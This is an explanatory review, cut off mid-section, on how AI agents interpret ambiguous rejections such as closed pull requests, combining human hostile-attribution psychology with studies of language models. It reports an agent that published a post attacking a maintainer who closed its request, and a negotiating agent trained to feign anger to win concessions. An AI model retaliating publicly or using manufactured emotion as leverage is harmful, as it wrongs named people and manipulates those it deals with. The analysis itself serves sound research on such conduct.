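# How AI agents interpret ambiguous rejection and when they attribute hostile intent

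## What counts as over-reading hostility in a rejection

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as editing files, running programs or posting messages, with little or no human direction at each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. An operator may give an agent a broad assignment, such as finding and fixing bugs in public software projects, and check on it only occasionally, so the agent often receives other people's reactions to its work while no one is supervising it.

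Much of that work happens on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. To change a project there, a contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a short explanation. A maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, then merges the request into the code or closes it, and closure is an ordinary outcome. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened between January and August 2025. In the collection's better-known projects, maintainers accepted 83% of people's requests and between 55% and 86% of agents' requests, depending on the agent.

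Maintainers and website staff can also moderate agents by hiding a comment, locking a discussion, or warning or blocking an account, often with little explanation. A refusal, curt reply or moderation decision is an ambiguous rejection when the available evidence doesn't establish the motive behind it. Hostile attribution is the judgment that the other party meant harm or acted from malice or prejudice. Psychologists have long studied people who make that judgment too readily, and agents can make it too. After Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, closed one agent's pull request, the agent published a post explaining his motive with the words "It threatened him". Shambaugh quotes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

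### Event, inferred motive, stated motive, action

Take an invented case. A maintainer closes an agent's pull request and writes a single word, "Closing."

The event is who closed the request, when, and in what words, all of which anyone could check in the project's public record. The inferred motive is the explanation that guides the agent's later choices, for example that the request duplicated another one, that the maintainer had no time, or that the maintainer despises AI. The stated motive is the explanation the agent writes in a reply, a blog post or its own notes. The action is what the agent does next, such as fixing the code, asking for a reason, moving to another project or attacking the maintainer in public.

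People often combine an event and an inference about its motive in a single claim, such as "They closed it out of prejudice." A reader who confirms that the closure happened can then feel that they have confirmed the prejudice too.

A language model's statements can be a poor guide to its actions. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' answers to standard personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and deference to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, where chance would give 50%. Telling a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often it gave way to a user.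 The study used short prompts and models that are now old, and the largest models did somewhat better, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, an agent could plausibly write that a maintainer wronged it, then fix the failing test and resubmit just as it would have done anyway.

An agent can also express grievance as a tactic. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a negotiating agent in two parts. A selector picks one of 28 emotion labels based on the state of the bargaining, and a small language model then writes a message expressing that emotion. The selector's reward rose when the other side conceded more than the agent did, and when the talks ended in a deal. It did not depend on whether the other side had done anything to be angry about. Removing the emotion channel made the agent's bargaining results substantially worse. Indignation from an agent trained this way is therefore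 evidence of what works in a negotiation, but very weak evidence of what the agent has inferred about its opponent. The study doesn't show whether coding agents ever complain for this reason, though a complaint would be useful to them if it might get a closed request reopened.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. An agent might never accuse anyone, yet avoid a maintainer or work around a block in a way that only makes sense if it treats the other party as an enemy, and a questionnaire would not detect this.

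### A standard for over-reading

An agent over-reads hostility when it judges a hostile motive to be more likely than the evidence it has at the time supports. An agent that infers malice from a rejection that says only "Closing." has over-read it, even if the sender turns out to have been hostile. Hostile attribution bias is a tendency to make this error across many cases, so a single bad guess does not establish it.

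The definition also allows for the opposite mistake, which is missing real hostility. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gave a large language model 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. The model correctly classed all 696 harmless ones as harmless but missed half of the 202 toxic ones. Some hostility comes from people with the power to moderate. Rahman and colleagues looked at sixteen users who had each appeared in ten or more toxic conversations, and fifteen were project administrators who had both written toxic comments and stepped in as moderators. Some hostility is also aimed at AI. An agent would be right to infer contempt in one case that Nakashima and colleagues describe, in which a project owner closed an agent's request and promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP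 badge."

Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of five coding agents and another 109 from human developers, and had two annotators read every discussion. In 67.9% of the 654 cases, nobody had given a reason for the rejection. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for humans. Since human developers' rejections went unexplained nearly as often, the lack of a reason is weak evidence of prejudice against AI.

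*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure than Nakashima's. Of 353 rejected agent requests, 33.1% had no observable rationale, 35.7% were rejected for clear failures by the agent, such as code that did not pass its tests, and 31.2% for workflow reasons such as duplicates, superseded changes or inactivity. The figure is probably lower because Peralta's team first removed every request on which no human had commented, and counted failed automated tests as a reason even where the maintainer wrote nothing.

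Sometimes a rejection has no motive behind it because no person made a decision. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 228 of 600 rejected agent requests (38%) had received no meaningful human review, often because they sat idle or an automatic rule closed them. The agent can even close the request itself. Devin, one of the five agents in Nakashima's sample, has a feature that withdraws its stale requests, and inactivity explained 32.1% of the rejections of its requests.

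Maintainers rarely cite distrust of AI-written code as a reason for rejection. It was the stated reason for a single request in Nakashima's sample, or 0.2% of the agents' cases, and for 1.8% of the rejections in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), where another 38.8% had no explanation. These figures are minimums, because distrust may also be behind some unexplained closures. Even so, distrust doesn't imply hostility. A maintainer who rejects AI-written code because it takes too long to check has a reason related to AI but no malice. An agent could therefore be right that it was rejected for being an AI and still over-read the rejection as an attack.

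### A worked example

To work out how much a curt note should raise an agent's estimate that a closure is hostile, suppose that 2% of closures are hostile, and that a one-word closing note accompanies 60% of hostile closures and 30% of routine ones. These numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 closures, 20 are then hostile, and 12 of those come with a one-word note. The other 980 are routine, and 294 of them come with a one-word note too. An agent that receives such a note is looking at one of 306 cases, of which 12 are hostile. That is 3.9%, or about 4%. In the notation of probability theory, where H is hostility and N is the note, Bayes' rule gives

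P(H | N) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 0.04.

A curt note is evidence of hostility. A hostile maintainer is twice as likely as a routine one to write it, so it doubles the odds of hostility from 1 to 49 to 2 to 49, which is still unlikely. It is easy to focus on the 60% chance of a curt note given hostility and forget the 294 ordinary closures that look the same. This confuses the chance of a curt note given hostility with the chance of hostility given a curt note. Hanlon's razor, the adage that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity explains well enough, roughly expresses the same reasoning, though busyness is a likelier explanation than stupidity here.

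The invented figure of 2% is at least of the right order, if toxic language is any guide. Rahman and colleagues labelled over 124,000 GitHub conversations and found toxic comments in 1.19% of the pull requests that projects did not accept and in 0.23% of those they did. An earlier study by Sarker and colleagues, which they were re-testing, had found a rate of 3.26% for rejected requests. These figures don't measure how often maintainers close requests out of hostility, because "toxic" here covers rude, dismissive or mocking language from anyone in the thread, including the disappointed contributor, and would miss a maintainer who is prejudiced but polite.

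There is also little sign that reviewers are angrier at agents than at people. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. It rated most comments neutral and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than on people's. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misjudge technical comments. The pull requests also date from 2025 or earlier, and maintainers may have become less patient since.

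### When to act on a hostile reading

Believing there is a 4% chance that a rejection is hostile can cause harm only if the agent acts on that belief. How the agent acts depends on how bad it would be to wrongly assume hostility and how bad to miss it.

Let p be the probability that the closure was hostile. If the agent makes an accusation, it pays the cost of a false accusation whenever the closure was innocent, which happens with probability 1 − p. If it makes none, it pays the cost of missed hostility with probability p. Accusing has the lower expected cost only when

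p > cost of false accusation / (cost of false accusation + cost of missed hostility).

If a false accusation does 10 units of harm and missed hostility does 1, the threshold for accusing is 10/11, or 91%. These numbers are invented too, but the ratio is plausible when the accusation publicly names someone and the only loss from missing hostility is one unmerged patch. At the 4% probability of hostility that the curt note supports, the expected harm is about 9.6 units for an accusation and about 0.04 for restraint.

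To raise the probability of hostility from 2% to 91%, an agent has to move the odds from 1 to 49 up to 10 to 1. That takes evidence 490 times as likely under hostility as under a routine closure. The one-word note is only twice as likely. Nine such clues would be enough if they were independent (2⁹ = 512), but a terse note, a fast closure and a locked thread from one busy maintainer usually share a cause, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence for hostility. An explicit slur might plausibly be enough by itself.

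The result doesn't hang on the exact starting point:

| Share of closures that are hostile | Chance of hostility after a one-word note | Strength of evidence needed to reach the 91% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19% (the toxicity rate from Rahman and colleagues) | 2.4% | about 830 times likelier under hostility |
| 2% (the invented figure) | 3.9% | 490 times |
| 3.26% (the earlier toxicity rate) | 6.3% | about 300 times |
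| 10% (a gloomy guess) | 18% | 90 times |

A one-word note does not justify an accusation even if the weights on the two errors are reversed, with a missed hostility at 10 and a false accusation at 1. Missing real hostility could matter a great deal if, for instance, a maintainer is harassing contributors and nobody speaks up. The reversal lowers the threshold to 9%, but the note does not raise the probability of hostility that far from a starting point of 2%. Reasonable observers can disagree about the prior and the weights and still find that this evidence falls well short of supporting a public accusation.

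How much evidence of hostility an agent needs depends on the action it is considering, and milder actions require less. Politely asking for the reason does almost no harm if the closure was innocent, and it often produces better evidence than further thought would. A charitable reading assumes an ordinary motive until there is evidence against it. It is therefore mostly a policy about how to act, and an agent can follow it without believing that every maintainer is kind.

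*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether language models can follow the same rule in another form. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(r + 1), and setting r to one tenth gives the 91% above. The prompts presented the choice as a stated threshold, as a penalty for each kind of error, or as a bet. The strongest model plotted came closest to the instructed threshold under all three wordings. Weaker models' behavior varied with the wording, and they often required more certainty when the same choice appeared as a bet. But every value of r in the prompts was 2 or more, which means thresholds of 33% and below, so the paper did not test cases where a false alarm is the worse error, as it is with accusations.

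### What it means for a model to "attribute" intent

All of this treats an agent as having something like a degree of belief about a maintainer's motive, but people disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a pragmatic view of belief that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents the thing believed. On the pragmatic view, an agent attributes hostile intent if it behaves as one would expect of something that believed the other party was hostile.

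Smolin and Wilder tested this view experimentally. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, then checked whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to questions not used to fit that number. One domain, the party game Werewolf, is close to the present subject. One player is secretly the enemy, and the models read transcripts and judged whether a given player was the enemy, including whether they would vote to eliminate that player. For the most capable models, across the three domains, the hidden number ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the best of them, asking the model for a probability recovered more than 90% of that predictive power. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

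This result may differ from Han's finding that self-reports predict little because the two studies asked models for different things, and Han's models were older. Estimating the probability that a particular player is the werewolf is a judgment about a specific case, while "I am agreeable" describes the model's general character. For studying rejections, this suggests asking an agent how likely it is that a particular closure was hostile, and giving less weight to whether it describes itself as forgiving. Werewolf differs from GitHub in one major way, though, because its rules guarantee an enemy.

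The philosophical case for mental vocabulary goes beyond its usefulness for prediction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that it is reasonable by default to ascribe mental states to anything that appears to have a mind, unless there is evidence against doing so. The paper examines two kinds of such evidence. One is that the mind-like behaviour breaks down when circumstances change slightly, and the other is that its causal history explains it without mental states.

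In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers are too quick to use the language of intent. They compare research on scheming AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and observers took it as a new phrase. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions in full and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Summerfield's team see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in AI research, along with missing control conditions and words such as "pretending" or "willing" that the results do not justify. They liken a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody. They also caution against treating a model's written reasoning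 as a transcript of its thoughts, which matters here because an accusation often first appears in that reasoning.

They write that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description in many cases, provided that researchers establish what the terms imply. Calling something deception, for example, requires showing that the system kept an accurate picture of the facts while it gave out a false one. By the same standard, claiming that an agent attributed hostile intent would require more evidence than an accusation in its text. An angry post after a closure might reflect the agent's estimate of the maintainer's motive. It might equally come from imitation of the many angry posts that people have written after closures, or from an instruction to fight back in the agent's persona file, a text describing its character and values that it reads at the start of each session.

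Smith and colleagues explain that these possibilities are hard to tell apart because a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and a change in the prompt can alter either or start a role-play. Observers usually work out an animal's beliefs by assuming it wants food and safety, which is a good guess. Pure conversation makes the problem harder because everything a model does there is also something it says. Smith and colleagues expect agents to be more informative, since an agent takes actions that can contradict its words.

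They propose varying the circumstances. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. Whether it is manipulating its owner or repeating a trick that works depends on what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A similar test for a rejected agent would keep the closure fixed and change only the evidence about motive, adding a written policy on AI contributions in one version and an insult in another. If the agent's stated probability of hostile intent and its later actions both shift in the right direction, "attributes hostile intent" is a useful description of what it does. If it makes the same accusation every time, the phrase describes little more than the agent's wording.

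A test for over-reading hostility needs many runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave came from which line of reasoning they happened to start on. An agent that accuses a maintainer of hostility on one run might accept the same closure without complaint on the next.

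## How psychologists measure hostile attribution in people

In 1980, psychologists began measuring how readily people see hostility in others, and most of their subjects since then have been children. That year Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16. Some of the boys kept finding hostility in the pictures, even where the cues were unclear or friendly, and the researchers named this tendency hostile attribution bias. Kenneth Dodge's *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior*, also from 1980, dealt with a more specific situation, in which another child causes damage and it is unclear why.

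*Children's Defensive Mindset* (Dodge, 2024) describes the failed intervention that led Dodge to study hostile attribution. A prominent theory in the 1970s was that aggressive children cannot see things from another person's viewpoint. Dodge trained rejected, aggressive 12-year-old boys in that skill, using video cameras to show them what other children saw, and compared them with an untrained group. The training had no effect on their behaviour. Dodge eventually concluded that such children detect hostile intentions well but struggle to recognise, and believe, that somebody meant no harm.

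### The spoiled puzzle

For the 1980 experiment, Dodge recruited boys aged 7 to 12, half of them chronically aggressive according to teachers and classmates. Each boy competed for a prize in a puzzle contest against an unseen boy next door. During a break, he heard the other boy over an intercom, entering the room with his puzzle and remarking on how much he had done. This was a recording, and Dodge randomly assigned each boy to hear one of three versions. In the hostile version, the other boy said he would mess up the puzzle to stop him from winning, and a crash followed. In the benign version, the other boy offered to add some pieces, and after the crash he protested that it was an accident. The ambiguous version had only the opening remark, a pause and the crash.

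In all three versions, the boy lost his puzzle and his chance of the prize. The experimenter then left him alone with a half-finished puzzle that he believed was the other boy's, and secretly filmed him.

| What the boy heard | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Nonaggressive boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous intent | 20% | 7% |
| Benign intent | 0% | 0% |

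The damage was always the same, so the differences between the rows come from the evidence about intent. The two groups behaved much alike when that evidence was clear and differed when it was missing. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern if aggressive boys simply start with a higher estimate of hostility, because a starting estimate matters more when the evidence is weak.

Dodge's claim that the aggressive boys treated the ambiguous crash as if it were hostile seems too strong, because the 20% for the ambiguous version is closer to the 0% for the benign version than to the 47% for the hostile one. The groups may also have been small. All the percentages would fit groups of fifteen, which would make the difference in the ambiguous row three boys against one.

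The puzzle experiment recorded only what the boys did, so their reasoning had to be inferred. To study it directly, Dodge used vignettes, short written or spoken scenarios followed by questions. For example, a boy imagined that a classmate had spilled milk on his lap, then explained why it had happened and said what he would do. Aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time, compared with 17% for nonaggressive boys. Boys said they would retaliate in 60% of cases when they gave a hostile explanation and in 26% when they gave a benign one.

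If both groups retaliated at the same 60% and 26% rates, the aggressive boys would retaliate in about 35% of cases (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.26) and the others in about 32%. The gap in attributions would therefore produce a gap of only three percentage points in retaliation. Much of the difference between aggressive and calm children must arise before or after the judgment about motive.

### From a closed request to a reply

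In 1994 Nicki Crick and Dodge published the social information processing model, a theory that describes the whole sequence in six mental steps. Bias can enter at any of them. Dodge's 2024 book describes a revised version and the evidence for it. Suppose a maintainer has closed an agent's pull request with the word "Closing.", and the page also shows a "duplicate" label and a failed test.

The first step is attention. An agent that notices the curt word but skips the label misses the best evidence about motive. In one study of attention, 4- and 5-year-old boys had to press a button when a red light came on beside a video of puppets fighting or sharing. The boys whom the fighting slowed down most were also more physically aggressive on the playground.

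Hostile attribution happens at the next step, interpretation, when the agent settles on a motive, such as tidying up duplicates or dislike of AI. In 1986, Dodge and colleagues tested children's accuracy at this step with videos in which the actor's intention was clear. Nonaggressive children were better at recognising helpful intentions, and aggressive children were better at recognising hostile ones. The groups may have differed more in their threshold for calling an act hostile than in skill, since someone with a lower threshold will recognise more real hostility but also misread more kindness. A test for over-reading hostility therefore needs friendly and accidental cases as well as hostile ones.

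In the third step, the interpretation produces an emotion and a goal. The agent might aim to get the bug fixed or to be vindicated. Children who consistently named revenge as their goal in imagined conflicts, even conflicts with friends, had the most trouble with their peers. Dodge's version of this step emphasizes physical responses. Aggressive children's heart rates rose more sharply after they watched a provocation and took longer to settle. In a computer game against a fictitious opponent who stole points, players' testosterone rose by 7% after the first provocation, and those with larger rises stole more points back.

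The fourth step is to come up with possible responses. The agent might consider linking to the earlier request, asking for a reason, moving to another project or writing an angry post. Aggressive children tend to come up with fewer assertive responses and more aggressive ones than other children do.

In the fifth step, the child weighs these options. Reid Fontaine and Dodge proposed that a person scores each one by taking every outcome it might have, multiplying how strongly they expect that outcome by how much they value it, and adding up the results:

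acceptability = Σ (expectancy of outcome × value of outcome).

Suppose an agent gives an angry post a 30% chance of getting its request reopened, worth +5, and a 90% chance of damaging relations with the project, worth −4 (the numbers are invented). The post scores 1.5 − 3.6 = −2.1, so the agent doesn't write it. An agent that doesn't care about relations with the project would score the same post at +1.5, even if both agents agree completely about why the maintainer closed the request. Fontaine and Dodge also suggested that people who find no acceptable option may lower their standard and return to an option they had rejected. An agent that has asked politely and received no answer could be in that position.

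The sixth step is carrying out the chosen response, which takes some skill. A question meant as polite can come out as a demand.

The later steps explain why a hostile attribution doesn't always lead to an attack. In one set of studies, depressed children attributed hostility about as readily as aggressive children did, but they thought retaliation was a bad idea and preferred to withdraw. Similarly, an agent that stopped contributing to a project could have judged the maintainer to be as hostile as an agent that attacked the maintainer did.

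Attacks can also happen without hostile attribution. Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, which is angry retaliation, from proactive aggression, which is a means of getting something. Dodge and Coie filmed boys in play groups and recorded 551 instances of reactive aggression and 1,866 of proactive aggression. The boys' hostile attributions correlated weakly with their rates of reactive aggression (0.20) and almost not at all with their proactive aggression (0.05). The negotiating agent that learned to display anger because doing so won concessions would count as proactively aggressive, so a test of hostile attribution could miss its aggression.

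### A questionnaire for adults

One of the most widely used tests for adults is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which Combs and colleagues published in 2007 for research on paranoia. It has fifteen vignettes in which something unpleasant happens to the reader. The other person's action is clearly intentional in five, clearly accidental in five, and ambiguous in five. In one vignette, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh.

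After each vignette, people rate how intentional the act was on a six-point scale, then how angry they would feel and how much they blame the other person on five-point scales. They also write why they think the person did it and how they would respond. Trained raters score both written answers from 1 to 5. For the explanation, 1 means an accident, 3 means a somewhat deliberate act with no wish to harm, and 5 means a deliberate attempt to harm. For the response, 1 means doing nothing, 2 asking why, 3 telling the person not to do it again, 4 yelling, and 5 hitting back.

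The response scale would need changes before use on agents. An agent can't hit anyone, and the scale has no obvious place between yelling and violence for publishing an attack on a named person. It also scores asking why as more aggressive than doing nothing, although a polite question is often the best response to an unexplained closure.

Scoring the written answers takes a lot of time. In *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could score them. The models did not take the questionnaire themselves, so the results do not show whether language models are prone to hostile attribution.

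The answers came from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury, which can make people more prone to hostile attribution, and 85 healthy adults. The team fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smaller Flan-T5-Large, on the scores human raters gave half of the participants. For the other half, they measured the correlation between each model's scores and the average of two human raters' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the raters' average.

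| Scorer | Agreement on hostile attribution | Agreement on aggressive response |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater against the other | 0.87–0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Flan-T5-Large, not fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The fine-tuned GPT model seems to outperform the human raters, but the comparison favours it because the average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone, and so easier to match. More reassuringly, the model reproduced the difference between the groups. On ambiguous vignettes, human raters gave the brain-injured participants a mean hostility score of 1.97 and the healthy ones 1.69, and the model gave 1.98 and 1.68.

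The models did less well on answers from 146 undergraduates that a different team had scored, with correlations about 0.10 lower. They did worst on how aggressively students would respond to ambiguous vignettes, where the two fine-tuned models reached 0.54 and 0.48. Human raters also agreed less than usual on these answers, but still reached 0.78. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. Anyone using such a scorer on an AI agent's answers would still have to check it against human raters again, because agents' prose differs from that of the people in these samples.

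The human scores also show that people usually interpret others' actions charitably. Even when the act was clearly deliberate, healthy participants' explanations averaged 2.35, below the score for a deliberate act with no wish to harm.

### How strong the link with aggression is

Researchers have published more than 400 reports on hostile attribution and aggression, according to Dodge. *Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) combined 41 studies of children and found an average effect of d = 0.35, meaning that aggressive children scored, on average, about a third of a standard deviation higher on hostile attribution than nonaggressive children. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen aggressive child would outscore a randomly chosen nonaggressive one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.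 An effect of this size is useful for comparing groups but poor for predicting an individual child's behavior.

*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) extended the earlier analysis to 111 studies and 29,272 participants. It again found a positive link between hostile attribution and aggression that varied widely in strength between studies. The link was stronger when the situation engaged children's emotions and when the measure of attribution was more reliable. The earlier analysis had found larger effects in staged encounters with a real peer, and in stories read to or by children, than in stories shown through videos or pictures.

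Verhoef and colleagues also found that hostile attribution was no more strongly linked to reactive aggression than to aggression in general, which doesn't fit well with Dodge's account. This suggests that the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression is less sharp in practice than in theory. It doesn't refute the distinction, because they excluded proactive aggression wherever a study had measured it separately, and "aggression in general" includes plenty of reactive aggression.

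There is much less research on adults. *Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults* (2019), a systematic review, found the same association in groups ranging from students to forensic psychiatric patients. The review called its conclusions preliminary because most studies had measured everything at one point in time, often with weak instruments.

It is harder to establish whether hostile attributions cause aggression. Aggression could also lead to hostile attributions, since a child who hits others will meet real hostility and learn to expect it. The best evidence that attributions come first is probably a study by Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), who followed 1,299 children from twelve communities in nine countries for four years. They gave each child ten vignettes. In every community, children were more likely to predict that they would retaliate when they gave a hostile explanation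 than when they gave a benign one. Hostile attributions at age 10 also predicted growth in aggression between 9 and 11, after the researchers controlled for aggression at 9. But *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) found too little evidence to conclude that retraining people's interpretations makes them less aggressive.

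Children gave hostile explanations 54% of the time in Zarqa, Jordan, and 17% of the time in Jinan, China. That gap is far bigger than the one between Dodge's aggressive and nonaggressive boys, whose rates were 25% and 17%. Communities with higher rates also had more aggressive children. Dodge suggests that some cultures teach children to be defensive, which may be right, but a child who suspects hostility is also more often correct where more children are aggressive. By the standard of over-reading used for agents, a high rate of hostile attribution is a bias only if it exceeds the rate of actual hostility, which vignettes about imaginary peers cannot measure.

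The wording of the question also matters. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a Brazilian study, just over two-thirds of 4-year-olds attributed hostile intent, and these children were no more aggressive than the rest at 6 or 7. The researchers had asked a closed question about whether the character was mean, and they suspect that it invited the answer. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully-victims* used four stories, including one in which a child is refused entry to a game. Interviewers first asked young children an open question about why the other child had acted that way, and offered a choice of motives only when the answer was unclear. Of the explanations, 15% were hostile. The two samples differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone, but asking an agent "Was the maintainer being hostile?" carries the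 same risk of prompting a hostile attribution.

A small experiment on adults suggests that what people say about ambiguous events may not predict what they do under pressure. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people how well hostile words such as "inconsiderate" and benign words such as "accidental" fitted ambiguous sentences. They also measured how strongly angry faces caught participants' attention. Then 53 of the participants played a reaction game in which the winner of each round blasted the loser with an unpleasant noise. Participants chose the volume and length of their blasts, and their supposed opponent's choices grew harsher in later rounds.

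Hostile interpretation of sentences correlated with self-reported aggression (0.36) and antisocial behaviour (0.28), but had no detectable correlation with the noise people chose. It was linked to the harshest blasts only under high provocation, and only among people who also noticed angry faces. The result may be weak partly because players could see what their opponent had picked, so the provocation was not ambiguous. The boys in Dodge's study also differed little when the hostility was plain.

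The combined effect remained significant after Puzzo and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but it needs replication. They had calculated that they needed 55 people, and 53 played the game. The provocation also had little effect. Average volume rose from 3.49 to 3.89 on a ten-point scale and average duration from 3.27 to 3.79, but neither change was significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

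### Rejection and the tone of short messages

A closed pull request is a refusal, and some people are especially alert to refusals. In 1996 Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman described rejection sensitivity, a disposition to expect rejection anxiously, perceive it readily and overreact to it. Their questionnaire describes situations in which a person asks someone for something, such as help or company. The score is how worried the person would be about the answer multiplied by how strongly they expect a no.

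One of their experiments resembles an unexplained closure. Participants had a pleasant first conversation with a stranger, who was working with the researchers, and then learned that there would be no second one. Some heard that the stranger did not want to continue, with no reason given, and others heard that time had run out. Rejection-sensitive people felt more rejected than others when the stranger did not want to continue, but not when time had run out. The ordinary reason removed the difference between the two groups, much as the benign voice did for Dodge's boys.

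Feeling rejected is different from suspecting malice. *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity* treats rejection sensitivity and hostile attribution bias as separate traits that may be linked. An agent could take the closure of one patch as a judgment on all its work, or on AI contributors generally, without accusing the maintainer of meaning harm. That would also be an over-reading, but the hostility questionnaire would not detect it.

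Agents mostly encounter refusals as short text, without the tone of voice that gave Dodge's boys so much information. Kruger, Epley and colleagues showed in 2005 that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in email. Senders expected readers to distinguish sarcastic remarks from serious ones about as well as listeners could, but readers did much worse. Kristin Byron argued in 2008 that readers tend to take friendly emails as neutral and neutral ones as negative. A maintainer who types "Closing." may therefore not realize that it could sound cold.

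*It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too* examined how adolescents interpret spoken comments. More aggressive adolescents gave more hostile interpretations when the comment was ambiguous and the voice neutral, but not when the words were positive and the voice was not. The researchers suggest that missing information leaves more room for a person's expectations than conflicting information does. A one-word closing note also gives its reader very little information.

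### What carries over to a language model

Dodge's comparison can be used with agents almost unchanged. Smith and colleagues already vary the evidence about motive while keeping the closure the same, and Dodge's design would add a friendly explanation to compare with the insult and the bare "Closing." It would also measure behaviour by giving the agent an opportunity to help or harm the maintainer, such as an invitation to comment on the maintainer's other work. An agent that retaliates equally in all three versions is aggressive, but it isn't misreading the maintainer's motive.

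Separating the questionnaire's "why did they do it?" from its "what would you do?" is just as useful. Researchers can then test whether a given model retaliates more on the runs where it infers hostility, and whether models that infer hostility more often are also more aggressive. Dodge found both patterns in children, but language models could show either one without the other.

Human averages are a less useful benchmark. Rates of hostile attribution run from 15% to over two-thirds depending on age, place and wording, so finding that an agent attributes hostility more often than people do means little unless both answered the same questions under the same conditions. It would be better to compare the agent's estimates with how often closures really are hostile.

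The explanations for hostile attribution bias in people may not apply to language models at all. Dodge traces the bias to physical abuse, harsh parenting and chronic rejection by other children, none of which a model has experienced. A model's hostile readings would have to come from another source, such as its training text, its later training or its instructions. A model also has no heart rate or testosterone. In children, emotional involvement strengthens the link between hostile attribution and aggression, which is a reason to test agents in live tasks as well as in stories. Agents may not show the same effect, because it is an open question whether anything inside a model functions like anger.

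Hostile attribution is also more stable in children than in AI agents. In a study that followed 585 American children from before kindergarten, those who gave more hostile answers to vignettes between the ages of 4 and 7 had more behaviour problems at 8 and 9, even after the researchers allowed for temperament and family background. An operator can rewrite an agent's persona file in a minute, so an agent's score for hostile attribution describes the model together with the instructions it had when it was tested.

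## What language models say about motives in written scenarios

Researchers have also given vignettes to language models. When a vignette leaves the motive open, no answer is correct, so the results show only whether a model tends to give kinder or harsher explanations than people who read the same vignette.

The most detailed evidence comes from a story about a whistleblower that Brotzeller and colleagues wrote for an experiment on people. The reader is a physician at a clinic where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for services that nobody provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer either tells nobody or informs the clinic's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and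 intent to harm. One harm statement was "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others." Participants also rated Bauer's moral character.

### The same verdict with different motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave the story to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered as 200 simulated people per version, with ages, genders and student status drawn to match two human samples of 125 and 742 people. The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95.

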